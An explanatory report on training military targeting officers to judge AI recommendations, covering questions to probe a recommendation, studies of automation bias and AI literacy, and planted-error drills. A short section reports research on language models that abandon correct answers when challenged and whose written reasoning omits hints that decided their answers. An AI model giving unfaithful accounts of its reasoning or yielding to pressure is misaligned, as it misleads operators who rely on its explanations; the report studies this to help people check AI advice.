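Suppose an officer doubts the recommendation to treat the community centre as a weapons store. "Is this right?" invites a yes or no that the officer cannot check. Four other questions produce answers that lead back to the evidence:

1. Which original reports and images does this conclusion depend on?
2. When did someone collect each of them?
3. What evidence points the other way, and which databases did the search cover?
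4. Which item, if it were wrong, would change the conclusion?

The system may list vehicle images from last week and one informant's report from Tuesday as the basis for the label. It may find no contrary evidence in the three databases it searched, none of which holds reports from aid agencies. The officer now knows that the "weapons store" label depends on the one informant and that nobody has asked the aid agencies.

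The fourth question works better as a test, in which the analyst removes the informant's report and runs the assessment again. If the label changes from "weapons store" to "unknown", the conclusion depends on the report. If the label stays the same, either other evidence supports it or a copy of the report is still in the system. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an analyst using one should run the assessment several times with the report and several times without it.

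The officer then has to check the critical item outside the system, such as by calling the informant's handler, asking the aid agency or requesting a new image at an hour when families would be visible. If there is no time for this, the officer should pass the doubt on with the recommendation, for example "one source for weapons, nobody has asked about families".

### Asking a language model whether it is sure

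When an officer asks a language model "Are you sure?", the question gives it no new information about the building, and its reply, however fluent, may mostly reflect how it reacts to a challenge. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how ten models responded to such challenges on seven kinds of classification task. When challenged, the models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their final answers were on average 17 per cent less accurate than their first ones.

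An officer also learns little when a model keeps its answer after being challenged. Suppose a model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and, when challenged, keeps 90 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it will keep 72 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so an answer it keeps still has an 18 per cent chance of being wrong. That is only two percentage points better than before the challenge, but the officer will probably be much more confident than the improvement justifies.

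Asking a model to explain itself has a different weakness, because the explanation may leave out what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the community centre case, a model could give a convincing explanation based on the trucks even though a rumour in the files had decided its recommendation.

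Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so a unit should also test how its own model responds when challenged. Staff can challenge it on questions they already know the answers to, then count how often it changes a right answer and how often it keeps a wrong one.

An explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. If one claim is that a patrol saw crates on 4 May, the officer can check it against the patrol's report.

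## What teaching people about AI changes

Much official training aims to teach operators how AI works in general, what it does well and where it fails. The Political Declaration, for example, treats understanding a system's capabilities and limitations as a way to reduce automation bias. Few researchers have tested whether this works. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that measured what people already knew about AI and from short lessons for analysts, school pupils and other volunteers.

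### A little knowledge

The largest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most rounds, a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

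Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and whether they had used it or written programs. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check its advice.

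If that is right, a one-hour introduction could make operators worse, by taking them from the bottom of the curve to its peak. But not every switch is automation bias, because the 25 per cent includes switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

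The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than it looks. In the regression, a score of x changes the log odds of switching by 1.289x − 1.547x². If the chance of switching is 20 per cent at a score of zero, the formula gives 16 per cent only at a score of about 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, it gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as at zero. The formula also puts the peak at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or 0.42, while the raw averages peak near the mean score of about 0.23, so it is unclear whether an average person is at the peak or well short of it.

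Horowitz and Kahn measured people's AI background but did not change it. People who write programs may differ from others in many ways, including patience with puzzles, and the regression controlled for only a few, such as age and education. The curve therefore cannot show how a course would affect an operator.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to future army officers. A course director at the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 took part in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, military technology and decision-making.

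The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

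The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds analysed. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so 3.9 per cent understates how often cadets accepted wrong advice when they received it. The last row comes from a regression that used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. Instructors should use its estimate for cadets, which is roughly one in twelve, with a plausible range of 4 to 12 per cent.

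Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets and the public were equally prone to it. The totals cast doubt on this because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, although the researchers describe counting only rounds in which it contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the experiment involved AI advice, so cadets should have received it in about 524 of those rounds. The table has 516. For the public, the expected number is 1,560 and the table has 1,592.

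In those rounds, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. This would explain why the cadets failed to switch so surprisingly often. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, they failed to switch in 229 of about 258, or nearly nine times in ten. They had scored 77 per cent in practice, so they probably already had the right answer in most of those rounds.

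The two groups may also have differed despite their similar percentages. Suppose participants' first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. In 100 rounds with correct advice, the AI would contradict cadets 23 times and the public 48 times. Participants could reject the advice only in those rounds. Without separate counts for those rounds, readers cannot tell which group was more averse to good advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

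The experiment also left out errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### How cadets responded to claims of testing

Before giving advice, each adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it. Averaged over human and AI advisers, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

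Relying more on an adviser described as "well tested" is an encouraging habit in future officers, since a system's test record is one of the few things an operator can learn about it before a shift. The habit didn't help cadets in the experiment, however, because the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

### Whether training explains the cadets' results

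Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training. Kahn and colleagues also favour that explanation, but accept that they cannot prove it because no one assigned some cadets to learn about AI and others not to. Horowitz also told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

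The two groups differed in more than their training. West Point selects its students, and 59 per cent of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the public sample, which came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft did not become easier in those three years. That is true, but people may have become warier of AI after seeing chatbots make mistakes, even without training at a military academy.

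The cadets may instead have resisted wrong advice mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft, or tried harder. The public scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, about what guessing between two answers would produce, even though those rounds had no time limit. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. In the 9,000-person survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

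The gap between the groups remained after the regression controlled for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. A person who guesses every time has about a one in five chance of getting at least four right, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference in ability.

If knowledge of AI were the reason, people with more of it should also have made fewer errors within each group. But the AI background score had no significant effect on following wrong advice, and the small estimated effect was in the opposite direction. This kind of regression tests for a steady rise or fall, so it could miss the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. The result still doesn't support the idea that more AI knowledge steadily protects people from bad advice.

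West Point could test the training explanation with little effort by choosing at random which classes take an AI course in the autumn and which in the spring, then testing all of them in between. If about 175 cadets in each group each saw one wrong recommendation, the trial would have a four in five chance of detecting a drop in errors from 18 to 8 per cent.

### Training analysts to spot generated images

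An operator who checks the data behind a recommendation may have to decide whether a photograph is real. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested a half-hour lesson in this skill on 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, took the lesson and then judged 40 different ones. The researchers split the images into two sets with a similar mix and randomly chose which set each analyst saw first. Most of the generated images had a real counterpart with a similar subject and pose.

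The teacher, an expert in the field, showed 50 generated images and 7 real ones. He pointed out signs such as extra fingers, waxy skin, garbled lettering, shadows that fall the wrong way and objects that could not work. The real images also had flaws, such as compression marks, so that analysts would learn not to treat every oddity as proof of a fake.

Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72 per cent. The gain was 14 points on real images and 4 points on generated ones, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The improvement on real images attracted attention because earlier courses had often made people suspicious of all images. In one course the paper cites, people became nearly 20 points better at spotting generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. Matthew Groh, who gave the lesson, told Kellogg Insight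 in *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) that recognising real images is "actually the hardest thing to do".

However, the paper's own averages point to a smaller gain, and mostly on generated images. The regression results give these accuracy rates, in per cent, for each set of images:

| | Set A, before and after the lesson | Set B, before and after the lesson | Average gain |
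|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72, 78 | 68, 73 | 5.5 points |
| Real images | 67, 71 | 61, 63 | 3 points |
| Generated images | 78, 87 | 77, 84 | 8 points |

The reported 9 points come from a different comparison. Analysts who began with set A went from 72 to 73 per cent, a gain of 1 point, while those who began with set B went from 68 to 78 per cent, a gain of 10. Kamali and colleagues treat the difference between these gains as the effect of the lesson. But both groups took the lesson, so subtracting one gain from the other cancels its effect. The difference arises because set A was easier, which reduced the gain for the group that moved from A to B and increased it for the group that moved from B to A.

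Other results in the paper fit the smaller figure. Analysts with no experience in digital forensics improved by 9.2 points, those with less than a year by 5.4 and those with more experience by 2.0, an average of 5.5 across the three groups. A separate analysis found that analysts became significantly better at telling the two kinds of image apart, and that they shifted slightly towards calling images generated, though this shift was too small to rule out chance.

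The lesson therefore probably helped, and there is no sign that it made analysts worse at recognising real photographs. But only the order of the images was randomised, and no group took the second test without the lesson, so some of the improvement could come from having already judged 40 images.

Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts straight afterwards, so they could not measure how long the gain lasted. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* suggests that such gains may last. In its experiments, people did worse than chance before a training exercise and better than chance after it, even 20 days later. The exercise covered only portraits from StyleGAN2, an older image generator.

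How an instructor presents the signs may matter. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which written checklists without pictures or feedback produced no significant improvement. By contrast, *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) found that specific tips on spotting generated images did help. Examples also go out of date, because developers keep removing the flaws that give generated images away. All the test images showed people, so the results provide little evidence about satellite pictures of a warehouse.

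### Short lessons about chatbots

Spotting a fake photograph is a different skill from deciding whether to accept an AI's advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson in the second skill on 36 final-year pupils in Estonia. Nineteen pupils, chosen at random, read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 read only a general introduction. All the pupils then worked on eight mathematics puzzles with suggested answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

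| | Lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected right suggestions | 37% | 19% |

The rise in rejecting right suggestions was statistically significant, but the difference in accepting wrong ones was not. Counting both kinds of error, the pupils who had the lesson misjudged about 43 per cent of the suggestions, compared with about 38 per cent for the others. This resembles the earlier hypothetical course that taught operators to reject more advice but not which advice to reject.

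The lesson took only about four minutes to read, and the groups were small. The results are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point fall in how often people accepted wrong suggestions to a 13-point rise, so they don't show that such lessons never work. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance, one by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. That warning explained when to doubt the system, which a general account of how chatbots work may not do.

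The pupils who had the lesson also felt that they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so an instructor who relied on a feedback form would have judged the lesson a success. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues that intelligence analysts urgently need basic AI literacy training, though not the technical skills to build AI tools. The case for some training is reasonable, but confidence is a poor target for it, because the Estonian pupils became more confident in their knowledge without getting better at judging the answers.

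Lessons in which people practise a skill may have more effect. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a chatbot in a science task, at least in the short term. The researchers recommend teaching pupils to regulate their own use of AI as well as how AI works, and measuring what pupils do rather than relying only on what they report. The advice would also apply in a targeting cell, though that setting is very different from a school workshop.

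### Warnings at the point of use

A warning takes less time than a lesson and can appear on the screen beside the advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments with about 600 people. Participants classified images of tissue samples for a made-up disease. Most first had help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, and then worked without it.

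In the first experiment, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, others that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and a third group received no figure. The two figures mean the same thing, but people who saw the error rate were less likely to follow wrong suggestions and less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes once they were working alone. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and show bias also reduced how often people repeated its mistakes when working alone.

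The carry-over matters for operators because an analyst who spends months with a system that labels every lorry near a fence as military may keep labelling them that way when the system is down. If he does, his agreement with the system will look like independent confirmation.

Warnings gave only partial protection. In the third experiment, people who had the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. That result depends on how bad the AI is, since a good system could have raised accuracy. But it shows that a unit can't make a faulty system safe just by adding a warning. A unit that knows its system's error rate could still display "wrong about one time in five for this kind of target" at no extra cost.

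### Teaching analysts to challenge a recommendation

A doctoral dissertation on military cyber intelligence tested ways to question AI output, rather than lessons about AI. Its 156 participants worked on problems of varying ambiguity, based on intercepted signals, imagery or open sources. One group used adversarial questioning (actively challenging a recommendation). Other groups generated alternative scenarios, used aids for reasoning about probability, or had no technique. Adversarial questioning worked best. That group's accuracy was 13 percentage points higher than that of the group with no technique, and the technique helped more when the evidence was ambiguous.

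The reported effect implies that an average participant who used adversarial questioning did better than about 90 per cent of those who used no technique. By comparison, half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses made no clear difference to British analysts' accuracy. An effect this large needs independent replication before anyone designs a course around it.

Dividing participants among four conditions and three kinds of intelligence also left an average of only 13 people in each of the 12 groups, too few to show reliably whether a technique suits imagery better than intercepts. And a single accuracy figure can't show whether participants rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice or did both. A unit that wants to try the technique could start with the four questions about sources, dates, contrary evidence and critical items, and record how often they lead staff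 to reject a correct recommendation.

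## Practising with planted errors

Besides warning operators that a system can fail, instructors can let them practise catching its failures by using planted errors, which are faults put into a training exercise on purpose to see whether trainees find them. The best evidence on this kind of practice comes from psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, who tested engineering students on a simulated spacecraft. The students' job resembled a targeting officer's in that a system diagnosed faults and recommended actions, and they could check the evidence before agreeing.

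### The Berlin experiments

The students managed a life-support system in which valves occasionally leaked and sensors occasionally broke. An automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. To check a diagnosis, students had to click to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each shown for only ten seconds. Two small side tasks also took up some of their attention.

In the group's early work, the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice, while others only heard that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that the trainees who had met false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. But when no alarm was showing, they checked the system no more than the others did. Even after practice, 21 per cent of the participants in this early work followed a wrong diagnosis, according to *Human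 Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

Bahner and colleagues then studied a different failure, the missed alarm. All 24 students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The results exclude one student who ignored the instructions.

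| | Practised with missed alarms | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault, with no alarm showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Eight of the ten students who had only been given a warning overlooked the first fault that the automation missed. They seem to have learned more from that failure than from the warning, because they did about as well as the other students on the second. On duty, however, an operator's first such failure may kill someone.

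Practice with missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. With about 11 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but a later one with 45 people had a similar result. A week after training, those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the system performs.

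Manzey and colleagues also tested whether one wrong diagnosis protects people against another. The aid diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before making a mistake, and for half of the 88 students it had also made a mistake at the very start. All of them had heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it, as Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in *Misuse of automation*, a shorter account of the same experiment. These are the numbers who followed the final wrong diagnosis:

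| | Early failure | No early failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Total | 2 of 44 (5%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant, although the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses the groups differed by only one person, so the experiment gives little evidence that the protection lasts through a long run of good advice. However, students who had met an early failure still checked more in the long sessions, even as their trust in the aid recovered. They looked at 97.4 per cent of the evidence they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others.

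Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the information they needed. The other five had opened it all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when the reading had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An instructor who only counts the files a trainee opens would rate these students as careful.

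*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still made the mistake after an early failure. But nine made it without an early failure, so the conclusion is not a good reason to skip training.

### Committing to a judgement first

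Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 studies with 19,774 participants, several of which tested such methods. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants had to wait for the AI's suggestion, others had to ask for it, and others had to commit to their own answer before seeing it. These methods reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, and people did about equally well with either when the advice was right. But the designs participants preferred were less demanding and tended to give worse results. Trainees' complaints about having to answer first are therefore not good evidence that an exercise has failed.

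Results from medicine are more mixed. Cabitza and colleagues, whom Romeo and Conti also cover, found that doctors who saw the AI's opinion first were more accurate overall, but its mistakes misled them more. When the doctors judged first, some clung to their own opinion and others came to trust the AI too much, depending on whether it agreed with them. Judging first can therefore lead people to miss some good advice, and how much they miss depends on how often the AI is right when they are wrong.

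The method also takes extra time. If it adds 90 seconds to each case, a cell that handles 300 cases a day needs another seven and a half hours of staff time daily. That time is easier to find in a classroom, but a unit on duty could use the method only for cases with one of the five checking triggers.

Shortening the time can make people rely more on the AI. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people with less time for their final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, although they resisted it better in tasks that required spatial reasoning. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar pattern in pathology. On average, participants moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's, and they appeared to give the AI's advice more weight under time pressure.

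Skipping a check can even be rational. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person who wants the best expected result should accept the AI's advice when:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Here P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of working out the answer, and γ + β is the difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. If λ is 5 points and γ + β is 50, an officer who would be right 90 per cent of the time should accept advice from any system that is right at least 80 per cent of the time. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. In a targeting cell, that could also reward people for ignoring good advice, so giving credit for correct decisions and making checking easier would be safer.

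Better displays may reduce that effort without improving judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that broke AI advice down by type of data, participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed good advice but had no detectable effect on how often they caught bad advice. Trainees therefore need to practise telling good recommendations from bad ones, using examples of both.

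### A 40-case exercise

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to AI advice to see whether users report them. It compares the idea to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. The paper reports no trial data, but the steps it describes and the Berlin results are enough to design a first exercise for targeting staff.

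The exercise has 40 cases, of which 32 contain a sound recommendation and 8 a planted error. There are four kinds of error, with two cases of each. For every planted error, the instructors also write a sound case with the same warning sign. Without these lookalikes, trainees could score well by rejecting anything old or disputed.

| Kind of error | Example of a planted error | Evidence that exposes it | Harmless lookalike |
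|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | A "fuel depot" that became a bus garage three years ago | The newest image, beside two older ones | An eight-year-old runway record that is still right |
| One report counted twice | Two "sources" for a radio post, both quoting one informant | The same wrong street number in both reports | Two patrols that saw the aerial on different days |
| Sensor outside its tested conditions | Farm machinery under snow, labelled as launchers | The picture, and a list of conditions without snow | A real launcher in the same snow, which a patrol has confirmed |
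| Credible source contradicts the AI | An "empty" warehouse where an aid agency has housed families | The agency's report, in a database the system does not read | A denial from a source who has invented reports before |

Hunter and colleagues advise against errors that are too obvious or too trivial to reveal anything. Two experienced analysts who do not know the answers should test the errors by trying all 40 cases. Instructors should rewrite any error that both analysts find in seconds or that neither finds in the time allowed. A language model could generate errors faster, but instructors who write them by hand know exactly which item exposes each one.

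For every case, trainees receive a map with a label, a confidence score and a proposed action, along with a folder containing the images, the graded reports, the dates and the list of tested conditions. They can also search two further databases. They can accept the recommendation, reject it or hold it for one named check. They also write down the fact that decided their choice, such as "image from 12 March shows buses", because a ticked box would not reveal that someone had looked at the evidence but missed what it showed.

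In the first 20 cases, trainees study the folder and write down their own judgement before the recommendation appears. In the other 20, they see the recommendation first, as they would on duty. Each half contains one lookalike and one error of each kind, at irregular intervals so that trainees can't predict the next one. The first error should not come before the fifth case, because in an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it could do.

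Trainees have four minutes for each of the first 30 cases. After each one, the instructor takes a minute to give the right answer and show the item that proves it, including when a trainee was right to accept the recommendation. For the last ten cases, trainees have only two minutes each and get no feedback until the end, because officers on duty often work fast and seldom hear whether they were right. The cases take 170 minutes, and a 40-minute debriefing brings the exercise to three and a half hours, not counting breaks.

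In the debriefing, the instructor uses the computer's log and the written notes to find out why each trainee missed an error. A trainee who never opened the newest image needs to make a habit of opening it. One who opened it but remembered a depot needs to slow down and describe the picture. One who saw the buses and still accepted the label may think that juniors have no right to object, so the instructor should ask about this. The group should spend as much time on the good recommendations it rejected as on the bad ones it accepted. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make people too sceptical, anxious about tricks, or inclined to use unmonitored AI tools instead.

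All eight planted errors are wrong recommendations. Judging by the experiment with missed alarms, practising on these errors may not help an officer notice a launcher that the system failed to flag. A short extra block could show six stretches of map with no labels, two of which contain a target. Trainees may find this harder. In one study that Romeo and Conti cite, users had more trouble detecting an AI's missed targets than its false alarms.

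### How many errors to plant

An error rate of one in five is convenient for teaching. If a real system errs once in a hundred cases, a set of 40 realistic cases would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no errors. A trainee would need 800 cases on average to see eight errors, which would take 53 hours at four minutes per case.

Trainees may wrongly expect the same error rate on duty. Suppose that after the course they stop 80 per cent of bad recommendations and 10 per cent of good ones. In the exercise, they stop about two bad recommendations for every good one. With a system that errs once in a hundred, the same habits would stop 8 bad recommendations and 99 good ones in every 1,000, or about 12 good ones for each bad one. That may be acceptable if stopping a recommendation means holding it for a two-minute check. Rejecting that many good recommendations would do far more harm,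 so the exercise lets trainees either hold or reject.

Rare errors create the opposite problem, because people are more likely to miss what they seldom find. Most of the evidence comes from searching pictures for objects, which is simpler than weighing intelligence. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when targets fell from 50 per cent of bags to 1 per cent. Experience does not eliminate the effect, which also occurs among radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

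Airports project fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage, which gives screeners more to find and regular feedback. A military unit could not safely copy this in live operations, because a planted error might get through and cause a strike. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors in about one in a thousand emails that an AI drafts for doctors, with the system blocking any faulty email from being sent. For military command and control, they rule out live drills and recommend long sessions in a separate training environment.

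Another remedy is a short burst of frequent targets with feedback, followed by a long stretch of rare targets without it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes experiments in which such bursts made people readier to report a target, and the change lasted into the next stretch. *How one block of trials influences the next* also found lasting effects of this kind in a large online study of skin images. Instructors can use this carry-over, but it is also a risk, because people who report more targets will usually raise more false alarms. The meta-analysis also covers an experiment in which researchers falsely told people they had missed targets. This helped people find more real targets, but officers should not get false feedback because it would give them a wrong idea of the system.

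Telling trainees the true error rate takes little effort and should reduce needless distrust, but by itself it probably won't keep them alert, since a warning helped the Berlin students so little. Long error-free runs take time, but they let trust recover and give trainees practice at checking when nothing seems wrong.

A reasonable compromise is to use the 40 cases as the burst. Instructors would tell trainees beforehand that the exercise contains far more errors than the real system makes, without saying how many, and give the measured rate in the debriefing. Over the next two weeks, trainees would work through 200 routine cases with two errors placed at random. At two minutes per case, that adds just under seven hours. Nobody has tested this combination, so a unit should compare it with the 40 cases alone before making it standard.

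### Arguing against the recommendation

Targeting staff usually work in teams, and the 2010 review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. On the Vincennes, several people repeated the same false report. One remedy is to assign someone to argue against the recommendation.

Teams of three can practise this on ten new cases. One person presents the recommendation, a challenger argues against it and the third person decides. They change roles after each case. The challenger has two minutes and must name a specific item that could be wrong and a way to check it, such as "both reports give the same wrong street number, so call the handler". A general objection such as "I'm not comfortable with this" would not count. Eight of the ten recommendations should be sound, so that the person deciding also learns to overrule a weak challenge.

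The evidence for this exercise is indirect. The dissertation on cyber intelligence found a large benefit from adversarial questioning, but it did not test teams whose members know the challenger is playing a part. Knowing this, they may discount the objections, or the challenger may repeat the same three objections every time. Having two people judge the case separately before they discuss it could be a better safeguard. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A unit with enough staff could have two people judge each case separately first, and assign a challenger only when they agree.

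### How quickly the skill fades

The Berlin group tested its students within hours of the planted failures, while an officer may wait months between a course and a system's first serious mistake. In the experiment with a one-week gap, people who had trained with a reliable aid began the test with a different level of trust from those who had trained with an unreliable one, but the difference disappeared during the three-hour session. The benefits of lessons in related skills, such as using Bayes' rule and spotting AI-generated faces, have lasted for weeks or months. These studies don't show how long an officer will keep checking a system that is nearly always right.

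Until someone measures how quickly the skill fades, a unit could run a 20-minute refresher every month, with five new cases containing zero to two planted errors in total. If most trainees still catch the errors after three months, the unit can hold refreshers less often. It should also hold one straight after any software update, because the new version may fail in ways that nobody has practised spotting.

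### What armed forces do now

Armed forces already use AI tools in exercises, but public accounts mostly describe speed. Accounts of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises and the Air Force's test of AI-written attack plans do not give the share of faulty recommendations that staff caught. The Army's newer Patriot training, in which trainees learn to question the system's classifications, is closer to practice with planted errors. The military drill that Hunter and colleagues describe is hypothetical, and no armed force appears to have published results from an exercise that planted errors in AI recommendations.

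Forces that run these exercises already have much of the material they need. A plan that sends an infrared-guided weapon through cloud is a better training case than a case an instructor invents, because a real system produced it and at least one person noticed what was wrong. Staff could save such cases after each exercise, remove the classified details and add them to the next set of 40.

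## Measuring whether trainees judge better

The 40-case exercise gives an instructor a record of which recommendations each trainee accepted or rejected. Two trainees with opposite faults can get the same number of correct answers, so the total alone may not show how their judgment differs.

### Three trainees, 100 cases

Suppose three trainees each judge the same 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads a trainee to the right answer, and that rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong answer.

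| | Trainee A | Trainee B | Trainee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Score | 80 | 80 | 85 |

A checked nothing and B caught every error, yet both score 80. C has the highest score but let five errors through.

The ranking also depends on how many errors the instructor planted. If the trainees kept the same habits in a set with 95 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones, A would score highest with 95, followed by C with 87 and B with 76. With 50 right and 50 wrong, B would score highest with 88, followed by C with 81 and A with 50.

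The assumption about rejected advice holds when there are two possible answers. If trainees have to choose among several uses for a building, someone who rightly rejects "weapons store" may still pick the wrong alternative. If that happens half the time, A still scores 80, but C drops to 77.5 and B to 70. C beats A only if more than two-thirds of correct rejections lead to the right answer. But rejecting a wrong target can save lives even if nobody works out what the building is, so instructors should score the rejection and the replacement answer separately.

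Researchers often report an overall score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, which does not show whether people relied on the right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but participants caught no more of the wrong advice.

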